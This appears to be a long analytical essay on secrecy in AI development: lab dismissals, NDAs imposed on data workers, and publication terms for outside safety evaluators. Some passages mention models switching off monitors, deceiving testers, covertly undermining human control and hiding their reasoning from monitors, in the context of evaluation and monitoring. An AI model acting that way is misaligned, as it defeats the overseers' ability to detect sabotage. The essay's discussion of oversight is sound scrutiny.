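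Insiders also pose a real threat. Prosecutors say Alfozan, the OpenAI engineer accused of planting a recorder, also used an internal AI tool to find documents about executives' trips to Saudi Arabia. His arrest became public on 13 October, after the dismissals, so it cannot have caused them. But NDTV's sources say some employees had been warning the company about weak security since before it launched ChatGPT in 2022.

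Korbak, however, says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to outside groups or raise safety concerns. His claim is second-hand, and he has an interest in making the dismissals look harmful. No survey of OpenAI's staff has tested it. Mowshowitz, who worries about a chilling effect, observed that current employees had not commented at all. Their silence could reflect fear, but it would also fit a workforce that has seen the evidence and agrees with the company. Still, the dismissals probably frightened some employees. Staff know that three colleagues lost their jobs after OpenAI inspected their phones, and most presumably don't know which rule those colleagues broke.

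This kind of fear weakens outside evaluation because an evaluator can read logs but often needs an employee to explain which ones matter and what is missing from them. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, argued that AI labs alone currently decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. METR's report on Hugging Face was a partial exception, but it depended on OpenAI's staff being willing to talk.

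OpenAI may have good reasons for not explaining the dismissals in public. A detailed account could reveal the secret it wants to protect, harm the researchers' privacy or help their lawyers. But it could have told each of them privately, in writing, what they had done wrong, as Balesni invited it to do. It could also have issued a short, clear policy on outside contact that named the approved apps, the people who can authorise a conversation and the topics that are off limits. Such a policy would give a competitor nothing useful. The researchers asked for something like this in their letter, and OpenAI said it strongly agreed with their recommendations.

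### Congress and the new rules on outside contact

According to Common Dreams, Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, said on the day the news broke, "Looks like they're firing whistleblowers." On 29 October he and 19 other House Democrats wrote to Sam Altman. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reports that they asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why that justified firing them. They also asked whether the company had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns, and asked Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information.

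The lawmakers' letter also cited a New York Times report that two OpenAI employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face attack, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. If this is accurate, OpenAI's staff could raise such concerns internally, but doing so did not fix the problem.

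The lawmakers asked for answers by 13 November. Unlike a subpoena, a letter from individual members of Congress does not legally compel a company to reply, and OpenAI does not appear to have answered publicly as of early December. None of the three researchers appears to have sued.

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four outside evaluators: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo's terms contain some of the clearest published rules on how OpenAI's staff may talk to outsiders. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) reports that Apollo's team may discuss confidential topics only with authorised employees, and that formal conversations must be recorded. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* explains that Apollo also may not publish information from these conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms it or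 Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may tell readers when OpenAI declines to confirm something.

These rules would have helped Korbak in one respect, because a record of his conversations with METR could have shown whether he revealed anything he shouldn't have. But the company can also see from a record who criticised it. An employee who thinks a safety test was rushed may well say less if a manager could later read the transcript. Wang said she worried that staff would be "too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on".

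The terms also do not cover informal contact like Balesni's exchange with Greenblatt, who was not working inside OpenAI as an evaluator when they discussed the proposal. OpenAI does not appear to have published rules for such conversations, so its researchers still have to judge for themselves which ones could get them fired.

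## Contractors and data workers: secrecy passed down the supply chain

The researchers OpenAI dismissed had promised confidentiality directly to OpenAI. A data worker who rates a model's answers has usually signed an agreement with a vendor, and the agreement's terms may come from a contract the worker will never see. Some of the secrecy in these agreements protects users' data and unreleased models, but some seems to stop people from talking about work that may be making them ill.

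### What a vendor promises the developer

Anthropic's agreement for vendor companies treats information as confidential if someone has marked it so, or if people would normally consider it confidential in the circumstances. It also covers everything the vendor produces for Anthropic, so the sample answers and image labels a worker creates are confidential too. The vendor must keep all of this secret indefinitely.

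Most of the detailed obligations are in an attachment on privacy and security, and they have little to do with silencing anyone.

| Subject | What the vendor must do | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Admit only people who need the data, require multi-factor login, and promptly remove access when it is no longer needed | Data security |
| Logs | Record who reads, changes or deletes protected files, and keep the logs for at least 90 days | Data security, though logs can also help identify a leaker |
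| Vetting | Run background checks and have written confidentiality agreements | Both security and silence |
| Incidents | Tell Anthropic about a security incident within 48 hours of discovering it | Data security |
| End of contract | Return or destroy the data, and certify this in writing on request | Data security |
| Publicity | Make no public statement about the agreement without approval, and leave Anthropic's name out of marketing | Silence |

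The agreement also requires a vendor to tell Anthropic promptly if a government authority audits any business connected with the work. This makes sense for a data-protection audit, but Anthropic might also hear about a labour inspection prompted by a worker's complaint.

The 2022 contract between Meta and a Toronto virtual-reality studio is stricter in several ways. The studio made a fitness app and did not label data, but the contract looks like a standard form, so other Meta vendors may well have signed something similar. The contract makes anything the studio learns about Meta's "employment practices" confidential. The usual exceptions, for information the studio already knew or lawfully got from someone else, do not apply. The studio also may not "confirm or comment on any information, public or otherwise" about Meta.

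If Meta's data leaks, the studio needs Meta's approval before telling journalists, regulators or the people affected, unless data-protection law requires the disclosure. Meta has a reasonable motive, because different accounts from several companies could confuse the victims. But the term would also stop the studio from voluntarily warning a regulator without Meta's approval, and a court might well refuse to enforce it in that case.

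Another term forbids the studio from emailing Meta's staff at their work addresses, except for those managing the project. If the studio thought those managers were ignoring a danger, it would have trouble reaching anyone else at the company.

### How the duty reaches the worker

Suppose Anthropic hires a Californian vendor to collect ratings of a model's answers, and the vendor wants a firm in Nairobi to do half the work. The duty of secrecy would pass down in three steps:

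1. Anthropic approves the subcontractor in writing. The vendor remains liable for whatever the Nairobi firm and its workers do.
2. The vendor binds the Nairobi firm to the same duties of nondisclosure that it owes Anthropic.
3. The Nairobi firm has each worker sign a confidentiality agreement before giving them access to the project.

The duty of confidentiality can easily become broader as it passes down the supply chain. Meta's contract requires everyone below the vendor to accept confidentiality terms "no less restrictive" than its own, which sets a minimum but no maximum. The vendor's liability for a leak is uncapped in both contracts, so its lawyers have good reason to make the subcontractor's terms broader than required. The subcontractor's lawyers have the same reason when they write the worker's terms, and nobody in the chain has a financial incentive to narrow them.

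Protections for workers don't pass down as reliably. If a vendor supplies crowd work (small tasks distributed to many people online), Anthropic requires it to meet the minimum expectations in a set of wellbeing standards and to consider adopting the recommended practices. Anthropic can end the contract immediately if the vendor fails to do so. But the agreement gives no rights to third parties, so the workers could not sue to enforce the standards. It also specifies that the choice of California law is not intended to give California rights to people who work elsewhere.

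The vendor must cover Anthropic's costs if workers bring a legal claim against Anthropic, for example by arguing that it is their joint employer. Meta's contract has a similar term, which also covers unfair dismissal claims. A vendor might therefore discourage a worker from talking to a lawyer even if the developer never asked it to.

### Tracking software at xAI

xAI's AI tutors, who train its chatbot Grok by writing and rating answers, faced a different kind of control in July 2025. Business Insider reported that the company had told them to install Hubstaff, a program that employers use to track working time. Tutors without a company laptop were to put it on their own computers. xAI said the program would record the websites and applications they used during working hours, and presented it as a way to organise their work better. Hubstaff can also take screenshots and measure how actively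 someone is using the keyboard and mouse.

Some tutors objected on the company's internal messaging system, calling the plan surveillance. At least one threatened to resign, according to *Musk's AI firm U-turns on personal device monitoring policy* (Stephens, 2025). After Business Insider asked about the order, xAI told tutors who had requested a company laptop that they could wait for it to arrive before installing the program.

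The change dealt with the worst part of the plan. An employer can reasonably want to know whether its hourly workers are working, and it can check on its own equipment without seeing their personal files. On a personal computer, a screenshot could capture a private account that a California employer generally may not ask to see. xAI's employment agreement also allows much narrower access to personal systems than the plan did.

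Hubstaff's list of the websites a tutor visited during a shift could show that they had opened a regulator's complaints page or looked up an employment lawyer. It would be safer to do either on another device. Hubstaff was not a tool for enforcing NDAs, and there is no report that xAI used it as one.

A vendor can collect a great deal of information about its workers without access to their personal computers. *Auditing African Content Moderators' Working Conditions* (Tighanimine, Pidoux and colleagues, 2026) describes a former worker in Kenya who asked Teleperformance, a large French outsourcing company, what records it had kept about him. The company listed performance reviews, attendance, security-camera footage, building-entry logs, browsing history and system use, and said it deletes such records some time after a person leaves. These records come from the company's own premises and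 systems, where monitoring is common, but they would still show a manager which colleagues a union organiser met in the office, or whether he had read the union's website at work.

### Workers without a copy of their contract

Tighanimine and colleagues studied data workers' contracts through requests made under the EU's GDPR. Five content moderators in Kenya and Nigeria, who had worked for Teleperformance or for Sama, an American data-labelling company, demanded the personal data that their former employers held. People outside Europe can do this if the GDPR covers a company's handling of their data. Both companies first replied that Kenyan law applied instead, but sent at least some documents when the workers insisted. The process lasted from November 2024 to March 2025.

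Four of the five received a contract or a letter of appointment, and the two Sama workers also received their NDAs. Sama had not given them copies when it hired them. One NDA arrived without the page containing clauses 4 to 11, including the clause that set how long the secrecy lasted and the one that let Sama seek a court order against the worker. Sama sent the full version after a second request.

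Tighanimine and colleagues describe the NDA as unusually restrictive. It was labelled "mutual", but its definition of confidential information covered information about employees and anything related to Sama's operations. Under that wording, a moderator who told a union organiser how many hours she worked might have breached it. The duty of confidentiality lasted five years after the job ended.

Some of these terms are less unusual than the study suggests. Anthropic's agreement for individual contractors also has a five-year limit, and xAI's well-paid engineers also agree to court orders. The definition is much harder to defend, because it can cover a worker's own hours and tasks. The failure to give workers a copy is also much harder to defend. People can't precisely follow a rule they can't reread, so a cautious worker will assume that it forbids everything.

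Five people are far too few to show what is typical. All five also co-wrote the study and are active in a moderators' union, so they have a stake in what it says. But the study's main evidence is the companies' paperwork, which is more reliable than anyone's memory of what they signed.

It is hard to establish how many workers know which company they are working for. Contracts often hid the nature of the work. Teleperformance hired one moderator as a "Swahili customer representative" and told him the job would only involve translating text. Still, many workers seem to learn who the client is. Altiorem's *The hidden human cost of content moderation and data labelling*, a summary of an investigation by the human rights organisation Equidem, reports that of 113 people interviewed, 42 worked for subcontractors of Meta, 24 for subcontractors of ByteDance (TikTok's parent company) and 17 for subcontractors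 of OpenAI.

### Family, therapists and unions

Equidem interviewed those 113 data labellers and moderators between August and October 2024. Its report *Scroll. Click. Suffer* (2025) lists Colombia, Ghana, Kenya and the Philippines as the countries covered. *How NDAs Became the AI Industry's Tool for Surveillance and Silence* (Shivakumar and Bhattacharjee, 2025), an article by a consultant to Equidem and Equidem's head of research, reports that 75 of the 105 workers approached in Colombia and 68 of the 110 approached in Kenya declined to be interviewed, or about two thirds across the two countries.

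Equidem got its explanation for the refusals from organisers and union leaders, who blamed NDAs, rather than from the people who refused. These sources know the workers well, but they also campaign against the agreements. Some people probably refused because they were tired, distrusted strangers or would have feared for their jobs even without an NDA. To separate these causes, a researcher would have to compare workers who had signed an NDA with similar workers who hadn't.

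Some data workers believe their NDAs forbid almost any conversation about the job. Onyango, a Kenyan who labelled data for subcontractors of Meta and OpenAI, said he could not tell even his family about his work: "I have kept everything bottled inside of me." Shivakumar and Bhattacharjee report that others were afraid to talk to their therapists. Even OpenAI's 2024 exit agreement let departing employees discuss its terms with close family.

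These workers may misunderstand what they signed. A moderator could probably tell a therapist that she has nightmares about a video without naming the client or describing an internal rule. But Sama's definition of confidential information is broad enough to make her hesitate, and she would have to decide without a copy of the agreement. The vendors that Equidem's interviewees worked for may have narrower or broader agreements.

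NDAs can also hinder union organisers, who need to compare pay, targets and injuries across a workplace before they can bargain over them. CWA, a US union of communications workers, argues that data workers should be able to take collective action without fear of violating an NDA. US labour law protects most employees who discuss pay and working conditions with each other, but not independent contractors.

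European moderators describe similar secrecy. Antonio Casilli, a sociologist who studies data work, told an interviewer that their employment contracts "are really NDAs disguised as work contracts", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. That is an exaggeration for the African contracts, which covered shifts and relocation at length but described the job vaguely.

People stay quiet for reasons other than low pay. *Content Moderation Futures* (2025) drew on workshops with 33 experts on moderation, many of them senior. Most of the participants from industry asked to remain anonymous, and only one of the 16 who were named was working for a major technology company at the time. The study mentions NDAs as one of several barriers that prevent technology workers from talking even to researchers.

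### What the companies replied

Equidem sent its findings to the companies before publishing them. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Migrant data workers employed by third-party cos. for multinational tech firms* (2025) summarises the answers:

- Meta said it takes support for content reviewers seriously and requires the companies it works with to provide trained practitioners on site around the clock.
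- OpenAI said it had investigated and found no evidence to support the claims.
- Remotasks, a platform for labelling tasks, described its safety measures, including an anonymous hotline that is always open, and said it was making further improvements.
- ByteDance did not reply.

In this summary, none of the companies addresses the complaint about NDAs. Even if Meta's answer is true, workers may still avoid the counsellors, especially if they think a counsellor employed by the vendor might report what they say. OpenAI's denial deserves some weight because the company can ask its vendors for records that Equidem never saw. It deserves more if OpenAI's investigators spoke to workers, and if someone first told those workers in writing that their NDAs did not apply to the conversation.

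Outside pressure has had some effect on vendors. Tighanimine and colleagues describe how Fairwork, an Oxford project that rates employers, found that Sama met none of the project's standards for fair work. Sama then made 24 policy changes and received 5 out of 10 in 2023, but its score fell to 3 in the next evaluation. The rest of the industry does not seem to do much better. Brookings' *Reimagining the future of data and AI labor in the Global South* reports that Fairwork surveyed more than 700 workers on 15 digital labour platforms and that none of the platforms scored above the "bare minimum".

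### Fear of losing the next contract

Dana, the imaginary OpenAI researcher, stood to lose $1.25 million in equity by criticising the company. The two Teleperformance workers whose pay is known earned 30,000 Kenyan shillings (about $230) and 36,000 shillings a month. They had no shares that Teleperformance could cancel, and it would have gained very little by suing them for damages they could not pay.

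Their employer could punish them more simply by not renewing their contracts. One had a contract for only three months. At Sama, a worker who had received two one-year renewals was then renewed for one week, and after that for three months. When contracts are this short, a manager who wants to get rid of a worker for complaining can let the contract run out without mentioning the NDA. Even if a court struck down a data worker's NDA, she would still depend on her employer to renew her contract.

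Low pay also makes it harder for a worker to find out what she is allowed to say. One estimate suggested that a legal opinion would cost people leaving OpenAI a few thousand dollars, which is at least a year's pay at the lower Teleperformance salary. A Kenyan lawyer would presumably charge less, but would need to see the agreement. Migrant workers have a further worry, because in some countries their right to stay depends on keeping the same employer.

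A data worker who has already lost her job may be freer to speak than a researcher, because the company has little more to take from her. Dana's equity would still be under threat after she left. More than 100 former moderators in Kenya have sued Meta and Sama over mental health problems and alleged union-busting, and all five workers in the study by Tighanimine and colleagues had already spoken publicly about their conditions. But a few big outsourcing companies dominate the industry, at least in Europe, so a former moderator who wants similar work may have to apply to a company where managers know from press coverage that she spoke out.

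Current workers, who know what is happening now, therefore tend to say the least. The public mostly hears from former workers, and companies can answer that conditions have improved since they left.

### Secrecy about harmful work

Developers and vendors have good reasons to keep parts of this work secret. Moderators see private messages and images of crime victims, and a worker who described this material carelessly could hurt the people involved. If a company's moderation rules became public, spammers could learn to get around them. Labellers may see answers from an unreleased model or learn which skills a developer is trying to teach it. An NDA covering these things is justified, even when the person signing it is badly paid.

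None of this explains why workers should have to hide their hours, pay or insomnia. Shivakumar and Bhattacharjee report more than 60 cases of severe psychological harm in Equidem's research, including depression and suicidal thoughts. (Brookings instead describes 60 incidents reported by 76 workers.) Interviews cannot prove that the work caused every case, particularly as the people in the worst condition may have been the most willing, or the least able, to talk. But repeated exposure to videos of murder and abuse is an obvious cause, and a Spanish court has recognised a moderator's trauma as a work injury.

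Silence can harm someone in that condition. A moderator who thinks she can't tell her doctor what is wrong with her loses treatment to protect a client's secrets. A researcher who obeys an NDA may feel guilty about a danger to the public, but he can usually tell his doctor what is wrong.

Secrecy also makes it harder for new recruits to give informed consent. One Sama worker received a description of her duties that mentioned helping "our community" but not traumatic material, and never used the words "content moderation". Recruits whose contracts don't warn them could ask people who have done the job, but those people have signed NDAs. A company can fairly argue that adults may choose dangerous work for a wage, but only if it lets them find out that the work is dangerous.

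NDAs can also keep workers from warning each other about unpaid wages. AFP (2025) interviewed Fuentes, a data worker who said that an employer had failed to pay her about $900 for three months' work after changing its payroll software. Her NDA stopped her from naming the company, so other workers could not learn from her which employer to avoid. Because the company was not named, it also had no reason to come forward and correct her account if it was wrong.

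Equidem wants the companies at the top of the chain to suspend gag clauses. Suspending confidentiality altogether would expose users' data as well as abuses, so a narrower change seems better. Anthropic and Meta already require their vendors to pass duties down to every worker, and they could pass down permissions in the same way. One added paragraph could require each vendor to give workers a copy of what they sign. It could state that workers may discuss their pay, hours, health and the general nature of their work with anyone, and may tell a doctor, lawyer, union or public authority which client they work for.

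Vendors might still decline to renew the contracts of people who used that freedom. A developer could partly guard against this by surveying workers directly and anonymously, and asking vendors why they let someone go soon after a complaint. That would cost money. It would also weaken the developer's claim that it is not the workers' employer, so its lawyers might advise against it.

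## Outside evaluators and the right to publish

Unlike an employee who signs an audit clause, an outside evaluator is there to inspect the company, but the company still has most of the power over the terms of the access agreement. To judge a developer properly, evaluators need confidential material such as unreleased models, monitoring logs and conversations with staff. Developers share this only in return for a promise of secrecy, and the wording of that promise largely determines what the public learns.

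An evaluator that publishes without permission risks a lawsuit and the loss of future access, and American whistleblower laws offer it little protection.

### Early evaluations and the FrontierMath contract

METR did its early work on OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude under NDAs. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* calls this work "informal pre-deployment evaluation procedures" and says it was not an audit. The correction mattered because anyone who heard that METR had tested GPT-4 might have assumed METR had approved it.

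A confidentiality clause can also hide who is paying for a test. In November 2024 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, released FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems for measuring AI models. OpenAI had funded the work and could see many of the problems and answers. Epoch acknowledged OpenAI's support only in December, around the time OpenAI announced a record score for its o3 model. In January 2025 Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, explained on LessWrong that the contract had forbidden Epoch to disclose the funding or the access.

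The mathematicians who wrote the problems knew little more than the public did. Besiroglu said Epoch had told only some of them that an AI company was paying, and had never named the company. He added that OpenAI had promised verbally not to train models on the problems, and that Epoch was holding some back to check the results independently.

OpenAI may have had an ordinary commercial reason for secrecy, since competitors would have learned from its involvement which skills it was working on. That could justify keeping its name out of the press until o3 was ready. But if the contract had allowed it, Epoch could have told the contributors in confidence and let them decide whether to help. Nobody could interpret o3's score properly without knowing that OpenAI had seen much of the test. Besiroglu called the lack of transparency a mistake and said Epoch should have negotiated harder.

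### The terms of METR's four-company pilot

Some of METR's earlier contracts had required it to submit evaluation reports for approval, but by 2026 it had obtained better terms. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information about how they used and monitored them. METR wrote a private report for each company, and each company approved which of its non-public information METR could disclose. METR then wrote the public report. The companies saw a draft a week before publication but had no right to approve it.

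Each company could also leave the pilot without public notice at any point before it approved the release of its information. This probably made companies easier to recruit, because joining could not embarrass them. It also means readers know which four companies stayed, but not whether a fifth withdrew after seeing its private report.

The companies could redact or anonymise non-public details about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only when it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it acknowledged was subjective. It also set a "relatively high bar" for contesting redactions because it depends on good relationships with the companies. For the same reason, it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between companies.

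METR stands by its conclusions and has been unusually frank about these compromises. Any other evaluator that depends on voluntary access would face the same pressure to make them. More money would not remove that pressure, because donors cannot give an evaluator access to an unreleased model. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, according to *Updates*, its list of publications.

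### What the developers asked for in October 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI said evaluators should have "editorial independence". Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators published, because they feared the findings could reveal trade secrets. Reuters cites two unnamed people familiar with the talks, one of whom said Anthropic's position had softened by 8 October.

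Both companies objected to this description, but neither fully denied it. Anthropic said it did not accurately describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications. It confirmed that it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators while they learned how its models worked. OpenAI said it did not want approval over the full text of reports and that it normally redacted confidential information. It therefore still controls the confidential passages, which may contain the most important evidence. Reuters also saw an existing contract of the kind developers sign with evaluators, which can bar the evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent.

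The companies also worried that evaluators could carry secrets to a competitor. One proposal was to have company employees watch evaluators at work. Another would have barred evaluators from working inside two developers at the same time. Both measures are milder than a veto over publication, although an observer could discourage staff from speaking frankly.

### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic announced its new system on 15 October.

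| Tier | Access | Publication approval | Redaction right | Can the evaluator dispute redactions in public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest (includes SecureBio) | Narrow investigations | Anthropic must approve | Not described separately, since Anthropic can refuse publication | No such right announced |
| Middle (no evaluator named) | More information | Not needed | Yes | Yes |
| Highest (METR) | Similar to an employee's | Not needed | Yes, in narrowly defined categories | Yes, without revealing what Anthropic removed |

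SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Reuters reported that Anthropic would consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after the review. A detailed account of how a model helps someone make a pathogen could help an attacker, which is a good reason for caution. But a right to redact dangerous details would deal with that problem, while a right to approve the whole report also lets Anthropic block findings that are merely embarrassing.

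Anthropic's explanation that new evaluators need time to learn is partly reasonable, because a newcomer can easily misread a log and publish a false alarm. But Anthropic could prevent most such mistakes by commenting on a draft, and could publish a reply if the evaluator ignored its comments.

Approval rights also make favourable reports less informative. Suppose ten evaluators examine a developer and three find serious problems. If the developer blocks two of those three reports, the public sees eight reports, of which only one is unfavourable. Readers who know about the approval right still can't correct for it, because they don't know how many reports the developer blocked.

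### What METR can see and publish at Anthropic

Six METR employees have Anthropic laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams. According to *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, UA.News' summary of a TechCrunch report, Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. METR can publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices, and Anthropic cannot veto them.

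The agreement treats customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture (the design of a model's internal structure) differently from other material. Accounts differ on whether METR may see this material. Reuters described all three as off limits. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, an earlier version of the story, listed them as grounds for redaction and mentioned only "certain" architecture details. Both accounts may be right, since METR's researchers could come across an architectural detail while reading code, and Anthropic would then want to keep it out of their report.

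Customers have not agreed to let METR read their conversations, so excluding their data is easy to defend. Legal privilege also has a sound purpose, but it can expand if managers copy a lawyer into ordinary discussions about safety.

Anthropic had already let METR judge some of its redactions. In its review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2025) compared the redacted and unredacted drafts and commented on the company's choices. In a later review, METR (2026) assessed the redactions on four criteria, including their scope. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) notes that METR had seen five passages that Anthropic removed before publication. Readers still can't see the missing text, but they get a second opinion on whether the company had a good reason to remove it.

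Since the October agreement, METR has published two more reviews of Anthropic's work, on 20 October and 5 November. METR's new rights do not seem to have been tested yet in a public dispute over a redaction.

Anthropic compared the arrangement to the permanent presence of government examiners in the largest banks. The comparison is generous to Anthropic, because a bank cannot choose its examiners or ask them to leave, and they can order it to change its practices. METR is there at Anthropic's invitation and cannot order changes. But METR can tell the public more than bank examiners, who generally keep their findings confidential.

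### What OpenAI redacted in the summer of 2026

METR and Redwood Research had less freedom in their work at OpenAI. OpenAI first planned to give them two days on site for their report on the Hugging Face attack. The work took six days over three visits, and OpenAI provided a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after the researchers had pointed out gaps.

OpenAI redacted non-public information from the report. METR and Redwood also changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after hearing OpenAI's comments. They said the report left out nothing else important to their conclusions, and praised the access they eventually had. But they acknowledged that the risk of deterring developers from inviting evaluators after serious incidents had influenced their drafting and redaction decisions, so a developer can influence a report without having a veto.

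Between 21 July and 11 August, the two organisations also tested OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the evaluators had agreed to give the public only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently reveal any redactions.

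Keeping the full report confidential makes sense because it presumably explains how an agent could escape monitoring, but that does not justify hiding the existence of a redaction. The term is also hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement in October that evaluators can disclose whether it has made major redactions. METR and Redwood said they expected more transparency in future.

### OpenAI's four agreements of November

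Sam Altman promised in September to give outside evaluators "employee-like access". Under the agreements OpenAI announced on 16 November, the four evaluators can use some of the same resources as its own researchers, including source code, training data and saved versions of models, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

| Evaluator | Task | Main limits on access | Publication |
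|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly undermine human control, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six staff for four months, and only authorised employees may discuss confidential topics | Two reports, from which OpenAI may request redactions |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One training run, with a broader study of monitoring still to be agreed | Subject to OpenAI's general protocols |
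| Transluce | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, a few models and selected tests | One report, with redactions and no results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | Analysis of models' internal workings during training | "Deep access", without a precise public definition | Some findings, though its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assignment was less extensive than METR had proposed.

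Apollo Research's redaction terms with OpenAI are fairly good. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but it may not request a removal just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo says in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that it can also publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, a right it calls "meta-transparency". If OpenAI removed the evidence for a serious finding, readers would at least know that the evidence existed and how much its absence weakened the report.

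Transluce's agreement contains a more serious restriction. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that Transluce will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but can publish results only about released models. If Transluce found that an internal model deceived its testers, it could tell OpenAI's executives and the OpenAI Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee, which will receive the unredacted report. Transluce could not tell the public, which already knows least about internal models.

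Transluce will publish what access it requested, what OpenAI refused, and how the refusals affected its conclusions. It accepts no payment from OpenAI apart from the cost of computing, equipment and workspace. But OpenAI must approve each team member, and Transluce describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's.

Goodfire looks the least like an independent evaluator. Its work could make OpenAI's models safer, but much of it resembles ordinary consulting. thezvi relays a report that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, though evaluating a possible buyer is still awkward. thezvi also points out that none of the four assignments involves checking whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments.

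Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the evaluators seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), if an employee not approved by OpenAI approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Such an employee cannot warn the evaluator privately, and OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers after contact with outside experts gives staff another reason to stay silent. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that evaluators can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

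### How long a developer may delay a report

OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them. Constantin (2026) reported this in September as one of the seven principles for outside assessments in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists "responsible disclosure periods" among the company's protocols.

The practice of delaying publication comes from computer security. A researcher who finds a flaw in a program tells the company privately, waits for a fixed period (often 90 days) and then publishes, whether or not the company has repaired it. The delay protects users from attackers who would exploit the flaw. This works well for a flaw in a monitoring system, which engineers can patch. Delay is much harder to justify when an evaluator finds that managers ignored a warning, because no attacker could exploit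 that finding and the public may need it before the next model comes out. A fair contract would therefore allow delay only for findings that someone could exploit, and set a firm deadline.

### METR's proposed conditions

METR published its own conditions on 14 October, the day before Anthropic's announcement. It asked developers to allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and to be open about redactions and limits on access. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), METR also said evaluators should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.) In September, more than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, signed a separate letter calling for evaluators to have control over their own findings,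 broad access and protection from retaliation.

Anthropic's terms for METR meet much of this standard, since METR can publish without approval and publicly question redactions. OpenAI's terms for Apollo nearly meet it on redactions but fall far short on private interviews, because OpenAI chooses which employees are interviewed and requires a record of formal conversations.

No law yet settles these questions. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which leading AI companies signed in September, calls for independent evaluation without specifying how it should work. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". A developer that dislikes a report can choose a different evaluator for the next one. Common minimum terms would make this harder, provided that enough evaluators refused weaker terms.

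### METR's own confidentiality levels

METR also restricts what its staff may say. Its policy, which it outlined publicly in February 2026, sorts information into six confidentiality levels. The lowest covers public information, and the highest restricts information to a small group within METR. Only the researchers evaluating an unreleased model may know what it can do, which company made it and when the evaluation will happen. They refer to the model by an animal codename such as "playful-panda", even when talking to someone who already knows its real name.

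New staff practise answering awkward questions in mock interviews. The policy warns them that meeting titles on a room display and bets on public prediction markets can reveal secrets. It also warns against confirming that METR does *not* have access to a model. If an employee denied having access to one company's new model and declined to comment on another's, a journalist could guess which one METR was testing.

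Another rule tells METR staff not to use non-public information when commenting on AI companies. They may point out that a company's published safety policy lacks something METR recommends. Except in official communications, they should avoid sweeping claims, such as saying that no company is close to a certain capability.

These rules are stricter than most employees would like, but METR could lose its access everywhere over one careless remark. The rules also prevent the people who have seen the most worrying evidence from mentioning it in an interview. They can disclose it only in an official report, where the developer's redaction rights apply, so the wording of those rights matters even more.

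### Can architecture stay secret without hiding a risk?

Developers can argue that redacting details of a model's architecture does no harm, because most findings about risk concern what a model does. If a model switches off its monitor in 3 of 1,000 tests, readers can understand the danger without knowing the model's architecture. METR reported that the redactions in its four-company pilot removed nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions it noted.

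But architecture sometimes affects risk directly. The dispute over OpenAI's Astra concerned a design that reportedly let the model reason more while revealing less of its thinking. Suppose, with invented figures, that a monitor reading a model's written reasoning catches 90 percent of attempted sabotage, but only 60 percent after the developer adopts a similar design for its next model. An evaluator who could not describe the design could publish both figures but could not explain the drop. Readers would not know whether a better monitor would solve the problem or whether the model after that would be even harder to monitor, and other developers considering the design would get no warning.

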